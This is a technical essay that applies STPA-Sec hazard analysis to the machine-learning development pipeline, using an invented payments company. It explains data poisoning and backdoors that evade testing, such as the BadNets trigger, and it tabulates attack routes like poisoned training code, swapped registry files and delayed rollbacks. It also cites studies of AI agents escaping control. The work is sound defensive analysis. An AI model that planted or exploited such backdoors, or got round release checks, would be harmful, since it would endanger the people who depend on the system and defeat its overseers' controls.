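# Modelling the Machine-Learning Development Pipeline as a Control Structure That Can Be Attacked

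## Hazard analysis, attackers and the making of a machine-learning model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) is a method for working out how a system could reach a state that ends in a loss, such as an injury or a data leak, when someone may be trying to bring that state about. It is the security version of STPA, a hazard analysis method that engineers use on aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices. Both methods treat a loss as a failure of control, in which a person, organisation or program was supposed to keep something within limits, but the limits did not hold. Making a machine-learning model requires this kind of control at each step, as people and programs gather data, label it, train a model on it, test the result and release it. An attacker who interferes with any of these steps can change what the finished model does.

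### Losses as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis start from component failures. An engineer either estimates how likely each component is to fail and combines the estimates, or traces a chain of events, such as moisture corroding a metal tank until it bursts under pressure. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, accept that these methods worked well for the electromechanical systems of the past. The methods are less suited to software and people, whose mistakes do not follow a probability distribution the way valve wear does, and they can miss losses in which no component failed.

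NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example of a loss caused by interactions between components. As the craft descended, it extended its legs, and the vibration set off its touchdown sensors. On receiving their signal, the flight computer shut down the descent engines, as it was programmed to do after a landing. The craft was still 40 metres up, and it hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that every component performed as its designers had intended.

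Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a general theory around such cases. She sets out the theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Its central claim is that losses result from inadequate control over the development, design and operation of a system, with a broken part being only one of several possible causes. The theory includes development because some losses begin there. For example, the United States lost a Milstar satellite after a typing error in a software tape got past both development and testing.

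A household thermostat illustrates STAMP's terms. The thermostat is the *controller*. Switching the heating on or off is its *control action*, and the heated room is the *controlled process*. The reading from the temperature sensor is the *feedback*. The thermostat also needs a *process model*, a representation of the room's state, which here consists of the current temperature, the set temperature and a rule or two about how heating changes the current temperature. A human controller's process model is a set of beliefs.

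If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the sensor correctly registers warm air, the thermostat leaves the heating off, and the room goes cold. No part has failed, but the thermostat's process model no longer matches the room. The room gets just as cold whether the person left the lamp there by accident or put it there to freeze the pipes.

According to control theory, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. Thomas marks all four as potential targets for an adversary. Observation can fail without anyone noticing. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and saw an indication that it had moved when it had not. The wiring registered only that power had reached the valve. A test score can similarly mislead people judging a trained model, because it measures performance on the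 test but not what else the model has learned.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA turns the theory into a procedure. The analyst begins by identifying losses and hazards. A *loss* is any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, and Leveson and Thomas include the leak of sensitive information alongside death and damage to property. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The two are kept separate because designers control only the system itself. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction or move the nearest town, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard and deaths downwind are the loss. Leveson and Thomas advise a short list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, that leaves out their causes. The list could include "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground"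 but not "brake failure", which is a cause. The analyst then inverts a hazard to get a constraint, a condition that the system must enforce, which is called a *security constraint* where attackers are part of the problem.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Many of the boxes in the middle both receive and give commands. An airliner's crew, for example, takes instructions from air traffic control and gives commands to the autopilot. The diagram shows functions, not physical wiring. An arrow means that somebody can send a command, but the recipient may not obey it. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw, such as a controller who has to make a decision without any of the feedback needed to make it.

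Once the diagram is drawn, the analyst works out when each control action would be unsafe. An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Braking, for example, is unsafe during takeoff, though not in itself. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, a list they say is provably complete, and illustrate them with an airliner's automatic brake.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
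|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The brake stays off during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it |
| Given where it causes a hazard | The brake comes on during a normal takeoff |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brake comes on too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

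Duration matters only for continuous actions. Too little braking, or braking on one side, counts as an action given if it causes a hazard. Each entry in a full analysis names the controller and describes the true state of the system, even if the controller believes otherwise.

The controller's beliefs matter in the last step, which identifies *loss scenarios*. These explain why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would have no effect. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller or have a false process model. Suppose the brake stays off because its control unit still registers the aircraft as airborne. The cause could be that the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too little to signal a landing. Leveson and Thomas treat a scenario as unfinished until it includes this kind of explanation, since engineers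 cannot prevent bad feedback without knowing its cause.

### What STPA-Sec changed

Security specialists have usually started by listing threats, including who might attack, with what skills and by which route, and then put barriers in the way. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed starting instead from the vulnerable states that a system must not enter. They argue that a threat produces a loss by exploiting such a state, and that the system's structure allowed the state to arise. A vulnerable state is the same thing as a hazard. Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, gives hazard and vulnerability a single definition and counts both intentional and inadvertent losses.

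One reason to work in this order is that a system probably has far fewer vulnerable states than possible attackers and methods of attack. Defenders can also list those states without knowing who might attack, which helps against insiders and against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

In a security analysis, the analyst identifies losses, hazards, the control structure and unsafe control actions much as in a safety analysis, then adds deliberate causes to the loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read each piece of feedback and each control action. In the braking example, the wet runway is still a possible cause, but an attacker could also send false wheel-speed readings, delay the true ones by flooding the network or cut the power to the sensors.

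All these cases share the same constraint, that the brake must come on soon after touchdown. Engineers may have to enforce it in different ways, because a filter that handles a skidding wheel may not stop somebody who knows how the filter works. STPA is also a worst-case method, so an analyst can use it to rank scenarios by how serious the losses would be, but not to estimate how likely an attack is. A team that has money to fix only half of the scenarios on its list will also need some knowledge of attackers to choose among them.

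Analysts have since used STPA-Sec on autonomous vehicles and medical devices, according to *SAMD* (2026), which presents a tool for finding false-data attacks on medical devices that contain AI. Such products depend on machine-learning models, and the process of developing those models is also a system with its own controllers.

### How a machine-learning model is made

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. The development pipeline is the sequence of activities that produces the model and keeps it in use. Its stages are roughly the same for a road-sign classifier and a chatbot, though the details differ.

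Developers first collect data. For a large language model, this means text from a great many websites. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its guide to attacks on machine learning that attackers can target such sources. People then label examples, for instance by marking a photograph as a stop sign, writing a good reply to a question or picking the better of two replies. A sign classifier needs its labels before training starts, but a language model mostly needs them after *pretraining*, in which it learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text, typically by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Pretraining is expensive, and a small number of pretrained models support a wide range of applications.

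*Fine-tuning* adapts a pretrained model to a particular task using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. *Safety training* is later training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. NIST illustrates these stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions. Its developers first trained it on ideal answers. They then used human comparisons of answers to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

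Developers then evaluate the model on examples kept out of training, and usually test it for harmful behaviour as well. A version that passes goes into a *model registry*, the organisation's own store of model versions, from which it makes releases. A *model hub* such as Hugging Face, by contrast, is a public site from which anyone can download models. The organisation deploys a version and monitors how it behaves in service. For retraining, new data, some of it collected in service, goes back through the early stages.

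A single organisation seldom carries out the whole pipeline. NIST observes that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications. A company may fine-tune downloaded weights on purchased data, using software maintained by volunteers. It receives the finished weights, data and software but sees little of how they were made.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

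*Data poisoning* means altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger is an input pattern or condition that the attacker has chosen. NIST notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would make users suspicious.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor into a classifier of US road signs by poisoning its training data. The network classified an ordinary stop sign correctly, but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, one of the triggers, as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. The attacker adds pictures that carry the trigger and a wrong label. Because training reduces the error over all the examples, the weights come to fit both the poisoned and the clean pictures.

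Gu and colleagues define the attacker's aim by two conditions. A customer pays someone else to train a model *F* and accepts it only if its accuracy *A* on a private test set *D* reaches a threshold *a\**, or *A(F, D) ≥ a\**. The attacker's model must pass this test, and it must also answer every input that contains the trigger differently from an honestly trained model. The two conditions do not conflict because an ordinary test set contains no triggers. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Testing would have exposed that model, so nobody would have used it.

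Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are different. Poisoned data may only make a model perform worse, without adding a backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can install a backdoor without touching the data, by changing the training settings or setting the weights directly. *Backdoored weights* are trained parameters that contain a backdoor, however it got there.

### The pipeline as something an attacker can steer

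Gu and colleagues do not use STPA's vocabulary, but it fits their case easily. The customer is a controller, accepting the model is a control action, and the accuracy score is feedback. The score is correct, but the customer's process model, that this network reads road signs properly, is false, so accepting the network is an unsafe control action. The lander's engines shut down for much the same reason, but here an attacker deliberately caused the false belief.

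An analysis of the car alone would have trouble identifying the decision to accept the backdoored classifier, because that decision was made earlier, possibly at another company, and involved no controller in the car. The analyst would treat the classifier as one component among many and look for what could go wrong around it, such as dirt on the camera, a forged sensor signal or perhaps even a sticker on a sign. The remedy might be a second source of information about junctions, which would be worth having but would not address the decision to accept the classifier.

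Leveson's general model of a control structure can include development decisions because it covers development as well as operations, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) has already applied STPA to stages of a text-to-image pipeline. With this wider boundary, approving a dataset, instructing raters and deciding to release a model are all treated as control actions, and the people responsible for them as people an attacker could use. The benefit of widening the boundary is an open question. It may reveal constraints that can't be seen from the finished product, such as who has to check a dataset before training and on what evidence, but it may also produce a long list of scenarios that ordinary testing or later training would have dealt with anyway.

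## The development pipeline drawn as controllers and controlled processes

A particular pipeline makes it easier to judge whether the wider boundary is worth drawing. Suppose a payments company wants an AI assistant to maintain the software that moves its customers' money. The company downloads a pretrained model's *open weights*, parameters that anyone may copy, from a model hub. It fine-tunes them on code from public repositories and its own archive, then on ratings from contractors who pick the better of two answers. Once in service, the assistant reads bug reports, then writes and submits changes to the payment software. An automated test suite checks every change, and an engineer reads the larger ones.

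This invented company works in a common way. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021), in *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, drew on 20 interviews at 15 organisations and found that developers now rarely start from scratch. They use ready-made models and training sets, often without knowing how other people built them. One interviewee worried about being unable to tell whether somebody had manipulated a downloaded model.

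### Losses and hazards of the example

The company's stakeholders will not accept theft of customers' money (L1), disclosure of customers' data (L2) or loss of the payment service (L3). Five hazards can lead to these losses. These hazards are not taken from a published analysis, but they follow Leveson and Thomas's advice to describe system states without their causes.

| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
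| H1: The payment software in service contains code that can move money without the customer's authorisation | L1 |
| H2: People with no right to customers' records or access keys can read them | L1, L2 |
| H3: The payment software in service contains code that can stop it from processing payments | L3 |
| H4: An assistant that behaves in ways the company has not approved is able to change payment code | L1, L2, L3 |
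| H5: The company cannot quickly withdraw a version of the assistant or reverse its changes | L1, L2, L3 |

H1, H2 and H3 would turn up in an analysis of the payment software alone. H4 and H5 concern the assistant and the process that made it, and either can last for months before a bad line of code appears.

A backdoor is not on the list because it is one of several possible causes of H4. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023), an Aerospace Corporation study of AI-enabled systems, does list backdoor malware as a hazard. The system in that study uses an open-source language model, which could contain the malware. It reads managers' weekly reports and picks out risks that several customers share. The matching constraint is to scan the model for security problems and monitor the system, and a rule on acquiring models would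 enforce it. Naming the backdoor this early ensures that somebody scans the download. But that scan cannot catch anything that enters later, for instance through the contractors' ratings, whereas H4 covers both routes.

Inverting H4 gives the constraint that only an assistant behaving as the company has approved may change payment code. Nobody can check the assistant's behaviour on every possible input, so the people who handle the data, the weights and the releases must each enforce part of the constraint.

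### Six control loops

The company's control structure has six loops. The structure is new, but several of its loops resemble published ones.

| Controller → controlled process | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team → training dataset | Choose sources, filter files, approve a dataset | File counts, scan results, samples that staff read | The files are ordinary code and come from where they appear to come from |
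| Labelling manager → labellers | Write instructions, assign work, accept or reject batches | Agreement between labellers, spot checks, time per item | The labellers follow the instructions and disagree honestly |
| Training engineer, through the training job → weights | Choose starting weights and settings; start, stop and save | Error on training examples and on held-out examples | The starting weights are sound, and a falling error means the model is learning the task |
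| Evaluators and release manager → candidate version | Approve, reject or send back | Test scores, reports from staff who try to provoke bad behaviour | The tests resemble the work the assistant will do |
| Registry administrator → deployed version | Register, promote, roll back, withdraw | Version labels, file fingerprints, health checks | The version in service is the one the evaluators tested |
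| Monitoring team → live service and retraining | Raise an alarm, restrict the assistant, order retraining, select logs for it | Logs, rejected changes, incident reports | The logs show how the assistant behaves and are fit to learn from |

The output of each loop goes to another. The training job uses the dataset that the data team approved, the evaluators test the weights that the job saved, and the registry holds the version that passed. Each controller relies on work that it did not observe. The registry administrator, for example, can compare a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the evaluators recorded. A match confirms that both have the same file, but not that the file is free of backdoors.

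The training loop has two controllers. The engineer chooses the starting weights, the data and the settings, and the training program then adjusts the weights at every step to reduce the error. The program's process model covers little more than the current error, so it doesn't include where an example came from. Crombie and Byrne drew a similar loop, in which a developer sets tuning criteria, receives training results and compares the achieved rate of false alarms with the required rate. That loop enforces a limit on false alarms, which a backdoored model could meet.

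The table omits the model hub because the company cannot command it. The company can only choose whether to use a file from the hub, and the training engineer makes that choice. Independent developers who write public code are outside the boundary for the same reason.

Drawing the loops also exposes missing feedback. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied tools that generate images from text. In one of their diagrams, a responsible-AI analyst sends safety requirements for the dataset to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists. The diagram shows no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst, which suggests that nobody checks the dataset against the requirements. The researchers also found that model developers often use a dataset that another group made at another time, with no feedback between them. At the payments company, a training engineer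 who noticed the model writing odd code would need a way to tell the data team, but the table doesn't include one.

Missing controllers can be harder to notice than missing feedback. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model how a generic AI developer controls the AI agents it uses internally. The documents describe who or what enforces access rules, but not who writes them. They also give one controller the authority to expand a deployment, but name none with the authority to shrink it. The paper notes that such people may exist without appearing in public documents. The payments company has a related problem. The registry administrator and the monitoring team can both take the assistant out of use, and if each expects the other to do it, the company is in H5.

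### The trained model as controlled process and controller

During development, the model is a controlled process. People choose its data, a program adjusts its weights, and a manager decides whether to release it. Once deployed, the model becomes a controller. It makes changes to the payment software and receives test results and bug reports as feedback. Its rules for deciding what to change are encoded in its weights. No engineer wrote these rules, and nobody can read them directly.

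Rismani and colleagues make this change of role part of their method, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which adapts STPA's four steps to machine learning. One of their cases is an artificial pancreas that sets insulin doses using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In the design diagram, a developer controls the learning program by choosing its reward, simulated patients and settings. In the operating diagram, the program controls the pump by setting the amount and timing of each dose.

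A model's role can change even when the model does not. Another example is a Dutch system that estimates whether a premature baby is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its alarm is feedback if physicians may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is a control action and the system is above the physician in the diagram. Similarly, if the engineer who reviews the payment assistant's changes has time to read only a few of them, the engineer is hardly controlling the assistant, regardless of who has formal authority.

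Analysing the model as both a controller and a controlled process connects its operation with its development. When a controller issues an unsafe control action, an analyst using STPA asks whether it followed a bad rule. The analyst would look for that rule in the code of a conventional program, but for the assistant would trace it back to whoever approved the data, chose the starting weights or accepted the test results. An analysis that treats the model only as a controller cannot trace the error back any further than the model. *RL-STPA* (2026) starts from the controller role and reinterprets STPA's steps for control policies that a neural network has learned.

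Some trained models are also controllers during development. The PHASE guideline includes a classifier that removes unusual records from the training data for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The guideline's unsafe control actions for this classifier concern mistakes, such as removing too many records, running before anyone has dealt with missing values, or continuing to delete data while the system is in use. The payments company might use a similar classifier to filter its collected code. An attacker who could influence that classifier would then affect the assistant without editing any file in the dataset.

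### Where a dataset belongs in the diagram

STPA leaves much to the analyst's judgement, so Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to let others inspect those judgements. In machine learning, the hardest judgement may be how to represent a dataset, because published work treats it in four different ways.

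In the sepsis case, the collected dataset is a controlled process in the data-collection diagram and an input in the model-development diagram. PHASE draws inputs as horizontal arrows and distinguishes them from control actions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses one kind of arrow for control actions, which include both data and human commands. *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications* (Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson, 2020) describes feedback loops in which a model's recommendations become its next training data.

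These choices matter if an attacker publishes code with a hidden flaw and the payments company collects it. When the dataset is drawn as a controlled process, the analyst asks who approved it and on what evidence. This is useful because it identifies a named person. But the arrows stop at the dataset, so the diagram doesn't show how the examples change the weights, or why a few files might matter.

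Treating the data as a control action restores that effect to the diagram. The examples steer the training job, so the analyst can ask which ones would be unsafe to give it, or unsafe to give in a certain order. But a control action needs a controller, so the diagram must either include thousands of outside programmers who have no obligations to the company or show the data team issuing commands that nobody on the team has read. It is also easy to overlook storage under this treatment, because a command is over in a moment, whereas a dataset may stay on a disk for months after its approval, where somebody could alter it.

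An analyst would naturally draw the monitoring team's logs as feedback. Feedback ordinarily changes what a controller believes, and the controller then decides what to do. But when the logs are used for retraining, they change the model's weights without anyone deciding about a particular record. An analyst looking for bad feedback will ask whether the monitoring team drew wrong conclusions from the logs, but may not notice that anyone who can write to the logs can also influence the next model.

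PHASE separates inputs from control actions on the grounds that inputs do not constrain the process. That seems wrong for training data, since the examples constrain the finished model more tightly than most of the engineers' commands do. It is safer to keep the dataset as a controlled process, so that somebody is responsible for it, and to trace its later movements separately.

### Following the data

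Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) offer a way to do that tracing in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. They were responding to criticism that STPA-Sec overlooks data exchanges that play no direct part in controlling a process, and that it handles secrecy poorly. Other researchers had tried to fix this by relabelling the arrows of a control diagram as data channels. Yu and colleagues object that this approach still starts from the control loops and can miss the same things.

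STPA-DFSec, an extension of STPA, replaces the control diagram with a diagram of functions. A *function* takes inputs, processes them with an algorithm in a computing environment, and passes on an output. The analyst keeps STPA's first step, using confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts for finding vulnerable states. The analyst then looks for *insecure function behaviours* instead of unsafe control actions. A function may fail to run, run under improper conditions such as false inputs or a leak, or run at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, how other parts call it, its computing resources and its links.

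Fine-tuning at the payments company is one such function. Yu and colleagues did not study machine learning, so the examples in this table are new.

| Where the cause lies | Example from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The function itself | Somebody alters the training program |
| Inputs | The collected code is poisoned, or the downloaded weights contain a backdoor |
| Calling behaviour | Somebody starts retraining before the data team has checked the logs |
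| Computing resources | Another job occupies the processors, and the engineer cuts safety training short |
| Links | Somebody replaces the weights file on its way to the registry |

In this diagram the dataset is both the output of collection and the input to fine-tuning, and the analyst can examine its storage and transfer between those two steps.

Yu and colleagues tried STPA-Sec and the data-flow analysis on a system that locks and unlocks a car from a smartphone. The data-flow analysis produced a counterpart to every loss scenario they found with STPA-Sec, as well as others. In one of the additional scenarios, somebody ties up the computing resources so that a function finishes too late. Yu and colleagues say that STPA-Sec cannot identify this scenario, which is probably too strong, since Leveson and Thomas already have analysts consider an attacker who delays feedback by flooding a network.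 Still, a prompt about computing resources makes the possibility harder to overlook. The comparison covers one system, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that having the same people carry out both analyses may have influenced the results.

The data-flow diagram shows the step at which a poisoned file enters, but not who should have refused it or what information that person needed to decide. Yu and colleagues find that their extension identifies where a problem occurs, while STPA-Sec identifies the situation in which it occurs. They recommend the extension when data is the main asset and STPA-Sec when the main aim is to provide a service. The payments company's pipeline fits both descriptions, so the analyst needs the control table to assign responsibility and the data-flow diagram to find where somebody could tamper with a file, although neither shows which files are poisoned.

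### What published analyses have drawn

Few analysts have modelled the development side. Qi and colleagues searched for work that combined STPA with machine learning, robotics or autonomous systems, and narrowed 144 papers to 31. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process, and both covered the safety and security of autonomous vehicles. Three other papers covered security but modelled only operation. The survey stops in 2023 and includes only English papers with its search terms in their titles or abstracts, so it may have missed some.

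DeepSTPA, the method Qi and colleagues propose, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. They demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. The brake learns from simulated driving, so the data preparation loop becomes a simulation preparation loop, in which a developer designs the driving scenarios and the reward, including penalties for collisions. They identify an incomplete reward and wrong training settings as unsafe control actions. If the trained brake fails to send the correct signal, an analyst can trace the failure to either of these. An analyst who examined only the brake in operation would find the missing signal but not the developer's part in it.

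DeepSTPA also adds control loops inside the neural network, which makes the analysis longer and more difficult. One of its unsafe control actions is that a layer examines the image through too large a window and loses detail. The analysis attributes this action to the layer, but the window size is a developer's design decision. A backdoor would be harder to place in such a diagram because it arises from the values of the weights, not from a setting that a developer chose for a layer.

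All of this work is about accidents, and Qi and colleagues describe the incomplete reward and the wrong settings as human errors. PHASE also covers social harms, such as loss of privacy or creative diversity. It draws its boundaries around the work of development and use, because developers control the data and the design but not much of what a model learns. Its three cases, on sepsis, insulin and making storyboards from text, produced nine control diagrams. The storyboard case grew out of *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which analysed the preparation of training data, the integration of models into a product and artists' use of the result.

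Some hazards in these cases, such as wrong labels in the sepsis analysis's training dataset, would be the same if an attacker were present. The same team collected and processed the sepsis data, which saves effort but means that no second group would see a dishonest change.

Security analyses, by contrast, have mostly modelled systems in operation. *SAMD* covers medical devices already in use. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) applies STPA-Sec to similar devices and excludes the lifecycle failures that DeepSTPA covers. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) applied STPA-Sec to an AI system that supports human decisions, diagramming its users, data flows, models and feedback.

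Work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has a similar gap. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examines an AI agent that does research inside the company that made it. The potential loss is the agent's theft of the company's intellectual property. The analysis covers deployment but not the work that comes before it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also covers only operation, and lists systems that modify their own training among the cases it has yet to address.

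The closest match to an STPA-Sec analysis of the pipeline is Parada's (2023) master's-level thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*. It applies STPA-Sec to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and offers general recommendations. Parada argues that a systems approach suits machine learning because models with millions or billions of parameters are hard to explain. Supervised learning would cover the payments company's labelled data, but the assistant also depends on pretraining that somebody else did.

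The two reports by Shukla and colleagues come from the same university, and one shares an author with the thesis. Both are about security and include development, but neither identifies unsafe control actions. The 2020 report divides a machine-learning system into data, software, communications, people and environment, and treats each as a place to attack. According to the interviews, organisations use machine learning partly to find answers they did not expect, so anyone in the monitoring team's position may struggle to tell whether an unexpected answer is a discovery or a sign of tampering.

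An analyst studying the payments company can therefore take unsafe control actions from the accident studies and look for deliberate causes of them. In the braking case, a developer might forget to include a penalty for collisions, or somebody might delete it. A checklist could catch the omission, but it would not stop someone from deleting the penalty after the check.

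## How an attack on the pipeline becomes an unsafe control action

The unsafe control action occurs when the developer starts training with a reward that no longer penalises collisions, not when an attacker deletes the penalty. The developer's action is the same whether someone removed the penalty on purpose or lost it while tidying a file, so an analyst can cover many attacks with a fairly short list of decisions.

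Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a chain in which an attack leads to an unsafe control action, the action to a hazard, and the hazard to a loss. An accident follows the same chain but starts without malicious intent. They conclude that attacks and accidents arise from the same design flaws and that one fix may prevent both. Whether it does depends on where in the pipeline the fix is applied. A checklist completed earlier would miss a penalty that an attacker deletes afterwards, but a training program that cannot start without the penalty would catch both an accidental omission and a late deletion, unless the attacker can also edit the program.

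### Writing the action in full

Leveson and Thomas give an unsafe control action five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazards. At the payments company, the registry administrator puts a version of the assistant into service by promoting it. One unsafe control action for that command is:

> The registry administrator (source) provides (type) the promote command (control action) when the version behaves in ways the company has not approved (context) [H4].

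H4 is the state in which such an assistant is able to change payment code.

The context is easy to get wrong. "Promotes a version that goes on to steal money" gives the result but not the condition that somebody would have to check beforehand. "Promotes a version while wrongly believing it to be sound" describes a belief, which is a cause and belongs in the loss scenario. Leveson and Thomas warn against both mistakes. Security analysts may also be tempted to write "promotes a version that an attacker has poisoned", but that wording excludes a version that picked up the same behaviour by accident and includes one on which the poison had no effect.

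The table applies the four types to the promote command. These entries are new and do not come from a published analysis.

| Type | The registry administrator... | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | does not promote a corrected version while the version in service behaves in unapproved ways | H4 |
| Given where it causes a hazard | promotes a version that behaves in unapproved ways | H4 |
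| Wrong time or order | promotes a version before the evaluators have tested it | H4 |
| Wrong time or order | promotes a version before saving a working copy of the previous one | H5 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | (does not apply to a single command) | |

An attacker could target any of these. For example, an attacker whose backdoored version is already deployed benefits from delaying its replacement, and might do so by flooding the evaluators with false bug reports about the corrected version.

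Promotion has no duration if it is a single command. The analysis still covers a bad version that stays in service too long, by treating it as a withdraw command given late or not at all. If the company instead promotes the new version gradually, giving it a growing share of the work over a fortnight, the trial does have a duration. The administrator could then end it too soon, before anyone has given the assistant the kind of bug report that triggers its hidden behaviour.

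An engineer at the company reads the assistant's larger changes and might catch a bad one. Leveson and Thomas would still keep the unsafe promotion on the list, because an analyst using STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard fails. The same applies to any later training meant to remove bad behaviour. The company has a good reason to use such training if it works well, but the analyst still has to record the action it guards against.

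### Four routes to the same hazard

*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts loss scenarios into four classes by where the control loop goes wrong. The conditions below are Thomas's and apply to an action that is unsafe when given. The example attacks are new.

| Where the loop goes wrong | Condition | Attack on the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The inputs correctly indicate the context, but the controller gives the command | Somebody edits the release rules so that a failed security test counts only as a warning. The administrator follows the rules and promotes the version |
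| Feedback | The context is true, but the feedback does not adequately indicate it | Somebody publishes poisoned code, which the company collects. The trained version has a backdoor, but no test question contains the trigger |
| Control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The administrator promotes a sound version. Somebody with access to the registry swaps the file before the service loads it |
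| Controlled process | The process does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | Somebody places an altered version in a server's local storage and cuts the link to the registry. The server falls back on the local copy |

In the file swap and the local-copy attack, the administrator never promotes a bad version. The attacks only *emulate* the unsafe control action, in Thomas's term. A log of the administrator's commands would show nothing wrong, and no rule about which versions to promote would have helped. The service has to check each file's fingerprint before loading it.

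For an action that is unsafe when withheld, the last two conditions are reversed. The administrator promotes a corrected version, but either an attacker blocks the command or the server receives it and keeps using the old version.

Feedback can mislead a controller because it is false or because it is true but irrelevant. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) illustrates false feedback with a fire sprinkler. An attacker injects readings that corrupt the controller's process model, and the sprinkler starts too late. One remedy is a fire extinguisher, which works independently of the sprinkler's controller. An attacker could similarly forge the assistant's test report, but poisoning makes forgery unnecessary because the genuine report is already reassuring.

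A single attack can cause unsafe control actions in several loops. After the company collects the poisoned code, the data team approves the dataset, the training engineer starts a job on it, the release manager approves the result and the administrator promotes it. Thomas has analysts record each unsafe input from another controller as its own unsafe control action. They can then compare the points where someone could have stopped the sequence. The best point is probably the dataset's approval, because the poison is still in a file that a person can read.

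Some attacks fit more than one class. If somebody compromises the training software, an analyst who has drawn that software as the engineer's means of changing the weights will assign the attack to the control path, while one who has drawn it as a controller will assign the attack to the controller. This matters little as long as the attack appears somewhere. Thomas reports that in eight years of trials, including some at Google, his classes always revealed scenarios that people had overlooked. He is assessing his own method, and he also says that it has more rules and takes longer to learn.

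### Attacks in which every part works

The poisoned code gets through, and the company puts a backdoored assistant into service, even though every person and program has done the job as designed. The data team's scanner looks for known malware, and the files contain none. The training program reduces the error on the examples it receives, including the poisoned ones. The evaluation software calculates the score correctly, and the fingerprint in the registry matches.

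Most poisoning works like this because a poisoned example is a valid input. It has the right format, and the training program only fits the examples it is given. An attacker planting a backdoor also tries to preserve the model's ordinary performance, as Gu and colleagues did with their road-sign classifier. But if the attacker broke into the company's storage to alter the dataset, an access control failed, and clumsy poisoning may damage the model enough for an ordinary test to catch it.

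Asking which component broke won't help an engineer explain the backdoored assistant. Thomas treats the absence of a failure as evidence. If a sensor worked, its output was the specified response to its input, so the analyst can ask which inputs produce that output. Any strong enough vibration, whatever its cause, would produce the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown signal. Similarly, a pass from the payments company's evaluators means that the assistant scored above a threshold on the test questions. A sound assistant would do so, as would one with any hidden behaviour that the questions don't trigger.

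Attackers can exploit correct behaviour in operation too. Walsh and colleagues ran a wargame in which one team defended a swarm of surveillance drones and another planned attacks on it. The drones automatically left their routes to investigate ambiguous signals, so the attackers created such signals to draw a drone away from the real intruders. The defenders had prepared no countermeasure, and the attack succeeded.

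STPA-Sec suits such attacks because it does not require a component to have failed, but this can also lead to scenarios that are too vague to act on. "The tests do not reveal the backdoor" could apply to almost any model and does not explain why the tests miss it. The evaluators might have drawn their questions from old bug reports, none of which contained the trigger, and might not have known that forty of the training files came from one newly created account. The company can fix the second problem by giving the evaluators a *provenance record*, a verifiable record of where the files came from and what was done to them.

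### An attacker with a legitimate role

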